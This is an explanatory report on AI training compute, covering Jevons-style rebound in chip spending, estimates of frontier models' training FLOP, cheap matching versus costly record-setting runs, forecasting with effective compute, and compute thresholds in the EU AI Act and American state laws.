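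Usage limits are ambiguous evidence of a chip shortage, because a popular model can overload even a company with plenty of chips. They are also not new. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* described slow service and dropped connections in 2025, and suggested that Chinese developers release their weights partly so that others can run the models for them. The engineers' statements are stronger evidence because they concern research as well as customers, but they are anonymous.

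Z.ai says GLM-5.4 matches models three to four times its size, which is the most direct recent claim that design can replace scale. No independent test has confirmed this, and outside test results have fallen short of the company's claims before. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found that it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6 at 60%.

The claim is also about total parameters, not training compute. If GLM-5.4 needed only a third or a quarter of the compute of the models it matches, its design would be worth five or six months of growth at 15-fold a year, as long as American developers didn't have it.

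## What cheaper training means for future scaling

Spending on AI chips grew enormously in the fifteen months between DeepSeek's releases of R1 and V4. After R1 came out, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day in January 2025, and many commentators reasoned that developers who could do more with fewer chips would buy fewer. V4 brought further large savings, but Nvidia's shares rose by more than 4% on the day of its release, as Weijin notes in a newsletter essay on DeepSeek-V4.

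### When efficiency raises spending

A better algorithm lowers the price of a given result, so buyers want more results. If demand grows enough, they end up paying for more chips than before. Economists call this a rebound effect. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made this argument after R1 by citing the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

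The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, a 2026 paper on cryptocurrencies that run on useful calculations, gives the condition: total spending rises as the price falls only if the elasticity is above 1. If the elasticity, ε, is constant and algorithms become g times as efficient, then:

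new spending / old spending = g^(ε − 1)

For a threefold efficiency gain, with the price of a GPU-hour unchanged, this gives:

| Elasticity | Effective compute bought | Chips rented, and spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as much | 0.58 times as much |
| 1 | 3 times | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 3.7 times | 1.25 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 3 times |

Measured elasticities fall on both sides of 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites a figure of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013, averages of 0.63 to 0.94 from a more recent study, and about 0.5 from another. All three describe cloud computing in general, not specifically the matrix multiplication that AI relies on. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, finds that demand for language models is inelastic overall. It also finds that people used some very cheap models for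 so many more tasks that total token use rose. This doesn't show that spending rose, because token use rises whenever lower prices attract any extra demand.

These studies may miss slower changes in how companies use AI. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) splits the response to cheaper tokens into two parts. Companies sell more of what they already make with AI, and they redesign their products to use more tokens per task. The paper expects the first effect to be moderate. The second could push the elasticity above 1, because an agent that works on a problem for an hour uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers once. But the model is theoretical, and the size of the second effect is still an open question.

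Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, written shortly after R1 came out, also predicts that spending will rise, but argues that the Jevons paradox is a poor guide because most studies of modern energy markets find that rebound is too weak to increase total energy use. The essay looks instead at how easily AI can replace other goods and services, including human work. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, AI's share of the economy grows as it gets cheaper.

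The cost of a calculation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000, then shrank relative to the economy as the market matured. Epoch AI expects AI spending to avoid a similar decline for a long time because AI could replace labour, which receives about 60% of GDP, compared with 0.6% for all computing hardware. If AI is unlikely to replace much labour, there is less reason to expect cheaper training to keep increasing spending.

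Training has a second source of rebound, the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. Latent attention, shared experts and DeepSeek's load-balancing method should also improve the largest models, so the biggest spenders get more from each extra dollar and have a reason to train at larger scale. Distillation mainly makes catching up cheaper, so it doesn't give the leader the same reason to scale up.

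### Spending since January 2025

The large cloud companies increased their capital spending by about 70% in 2025 and planned similar growth for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected 2026 total at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June that five of these companies would spend more on capital in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

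AI developers' own spending on computing grew faster. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

This record refutes the prediction that efficiency would shrink the market for chips. Efficiency may not have caused the growth, though, since models also became more useful and developers' revenues rose sharply. Rental prices are better evidence than total spending because they reflect demand relative to supply. If better algorithms had left developers with chips to spare, the price of a GPU-hour should have fallen, but it rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

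### The largest training runs

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2, which is consistent with the growth in compute and implies that most of it comes from higher spending.

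Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. The table combines several of Epoch AI's figures with two others.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | Hardware and length of run |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8e25 | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4e25 | Benchmark scores |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | Hardware and xAI's statements |
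| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | Epoch AI's largest known run |
| Claude Mythos | April 2026 | About 1e27 | Informal guess |

Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For GPT-4.5, the estimate depends heavily on the method. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI put the model's training cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, running for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation, that would be 1.1e26 to 4.9e26 FLOP, or 1.7 to 7.7 times the figure in the table.

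No documented estimate of training compute appears to exist for the leading models of 2026. In May, Epoch AI said it had limited data on closed models after early 2025. The Mythos figure comes from a comment under *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter assumed that Anthropic could devote 300 megawatts of chips to a single run, which would provide about 4e20 FLOP per second in FP8. Three months at 40% utilisation then gives 1.3e27 FLOP. This estimates how much compute Anthropic's hardware could have supplied, and the company has not disclosed how much it used.

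### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

Each whole-numbered GPT model before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much compute as the one before it. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than even GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

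To use round numbers, suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. In this example, the reinforcement learning methods behind reasoning models could reach the same performance with about $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Tripling post-training would then cost another $4 million and help at least as much as tripling pre-training, which would cost another $40 million.

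OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training tasks and time. Time was short because Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, GPT-5 uses the pre-training of a model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with 3.8e25 FLOP, and the improvement since then came from post-training.

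Such cheap gains can't last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. In the example, that would raise its cost from $2 million to $20 million in four months and $200 million in eight. By then, tripling post-training would nearly triple the whole budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there is no public estimate of its training compute to test this prediction.

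The final training run has become a poor measure of what a developer invests in a model. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, yet OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It is also unclear whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training text. When several products share a base model, adding up their training compute counts the pre-training several times.

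Even the largest final training run is little evidence that a model is the best. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. At fivefold annual growth, compute would have grown 56-fold in that time.

### Matching a past model against setting a new record

More efficient algorithms reduce the cost of matching an existing model, but competition keeps raising the cost of building a better one. Suppose a developer trains a record-setting model for $500 million, about what Epoch AI estimates Grok 4 cost. The next table assumes that chip performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year and that the cost of record-setting runs keeps growing 3.5-fold a year. The first two rows use different estimates of yearly algorithmic progress, threefold from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study and 16-fold from the low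 end of the range in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

| Cost of the final run | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching today's record, algorithms 3-fold a year | $500 million | $112 million | $25 million |
| Matching today's record, algorithms 16-fold a year | $500 million | $21 million | $0.9 million |
| Setting a new record | $500 million | $1.75 billion | $6.1 billion |

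Even at the slower rate, setting a new record after two years costs about 245 times as much as matching the old one. The last figure in the 16-fold row is hard to believe for a whole model, though it may be realistic for a narrow set of skills. All the figures exclude experiments, which followers still have to pay for. They also use the purchase price of chips, while rental prices rose in 2026.

The cost of running a model of fixed quality has fallen even faster in some cases. Epoch AI finds annual declines of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. In *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects any capability that appears at the frontier to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

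DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million and Anthropic's $10 billion in quarterly spending therefore fit the same trend. DeepSeek's figure covers the final training run of a model that came close to a level others had already reached, while Anthropic's covers research, serving customers and training models meant to surpass the current best.

### What forecasters should count

A forecast based only on FLOP would have predicted that GPT-5 would be worse than GPT-4.5, so forecasters need to use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. With physical compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold if algorithms improve threefold and 50-fold if they improve tenfold, which is Ho's best guess. Uncertainty about algorithms therefore matters more to a forecast than uncertainty about physical compute, which Epoch AI estimates is growing 4- to 6-fold a year.

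*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong post, is an example of such a forecast. It guesses that the largest pre-training runs will grow 15-fold, from 1.3e27 FLOP in 2026 to 2e28 in 2028. A sparser mixture-of-experts design would double the value of that compute, raising the gain to 30-fold. But the post expects the 2028 model to have only about a quarter of the training text it needs, and so lowers the gain to perhaps 20-fold. These are one person's guesses, but the post states each assumption, so readers can substitute their own.

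Physical compute will probably not keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI warns this contribution could end after 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, if their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share reaches about 80% within five years. After that, continued fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

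Epoch AI's earlier forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, found that the data-centre campuses under discussion for 2030 could support training runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach the top of that range by mid-2029. If growth in physical compute slows, algorithmic progress may slow too, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the largest efficiency gains appear only at larger scale. Multiplying the two growth rates as if they were independent ignores this connection.

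Chip counts also leave out part of the improvement in hardware. According to a November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents and reinforcement learning depend heavily on memory and on links between chips.

### Laws that use compute thresholds

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 1e25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set their thresholds at 1e26 FLOP.

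The basic formula puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training at 9.7e24 FLOP, 3% below the EU AI Act's threshold of 1e25. Another trillion tokens of text would have reached it. The formula omits attention scores, which added about 13% to V3's arithmetic. A similar addition would put V4-Pro at about 1.1e25, before any post-training. The Act counts all the compute that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so V4-Pro probably exceeds the threshold. Outsiders can't confirm this, and a regulator would need DeepSeek's own records to do so.

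The American threshold of 1e26 FLOP has the same problem. Epoch AI's benchmark method puts GPT-4.5 below it, but the estimate based on the model's training cluster puts it above. California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, so the law stays relevant as post-training grows. Neither California nor the EU counts the failed experiments and unreleased models that take up most of a developer's R&D compute.

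A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time because developers keep using more compute. Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will have passed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold also stops covering capabilities it once did, because better algorithms let developers reach them with less compute. GPT-4 would exceed the European threshold, but DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model trained with a fifth of the compute, would not. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a capability that took 1e25 FLOP in 2024 would take about 1.1e24 in 2026.

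Lawmakers could lower the thresholds as algorithms improve, and the EU AI Act already allows the Commission to change its figure for this reason. But lower thresholds would also cover many weak models from developers who use compute inefficiently. Lawmakers could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. A threshold at one-tenth of Grok 4's training compute would be 5e25 FLOP, which would exclude both V4-Pro and Kimi K3, at about 2.2e25 each.

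A relative threshold suits a law meant to catch new capabilities, because those will probably appear first at the developers who spend the most. It does little to track dangerous capabilities that already exist, because developers can reproduce them with less compute each year. To track those, regulators need to test what a model can do, as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute did with Kimi K3.
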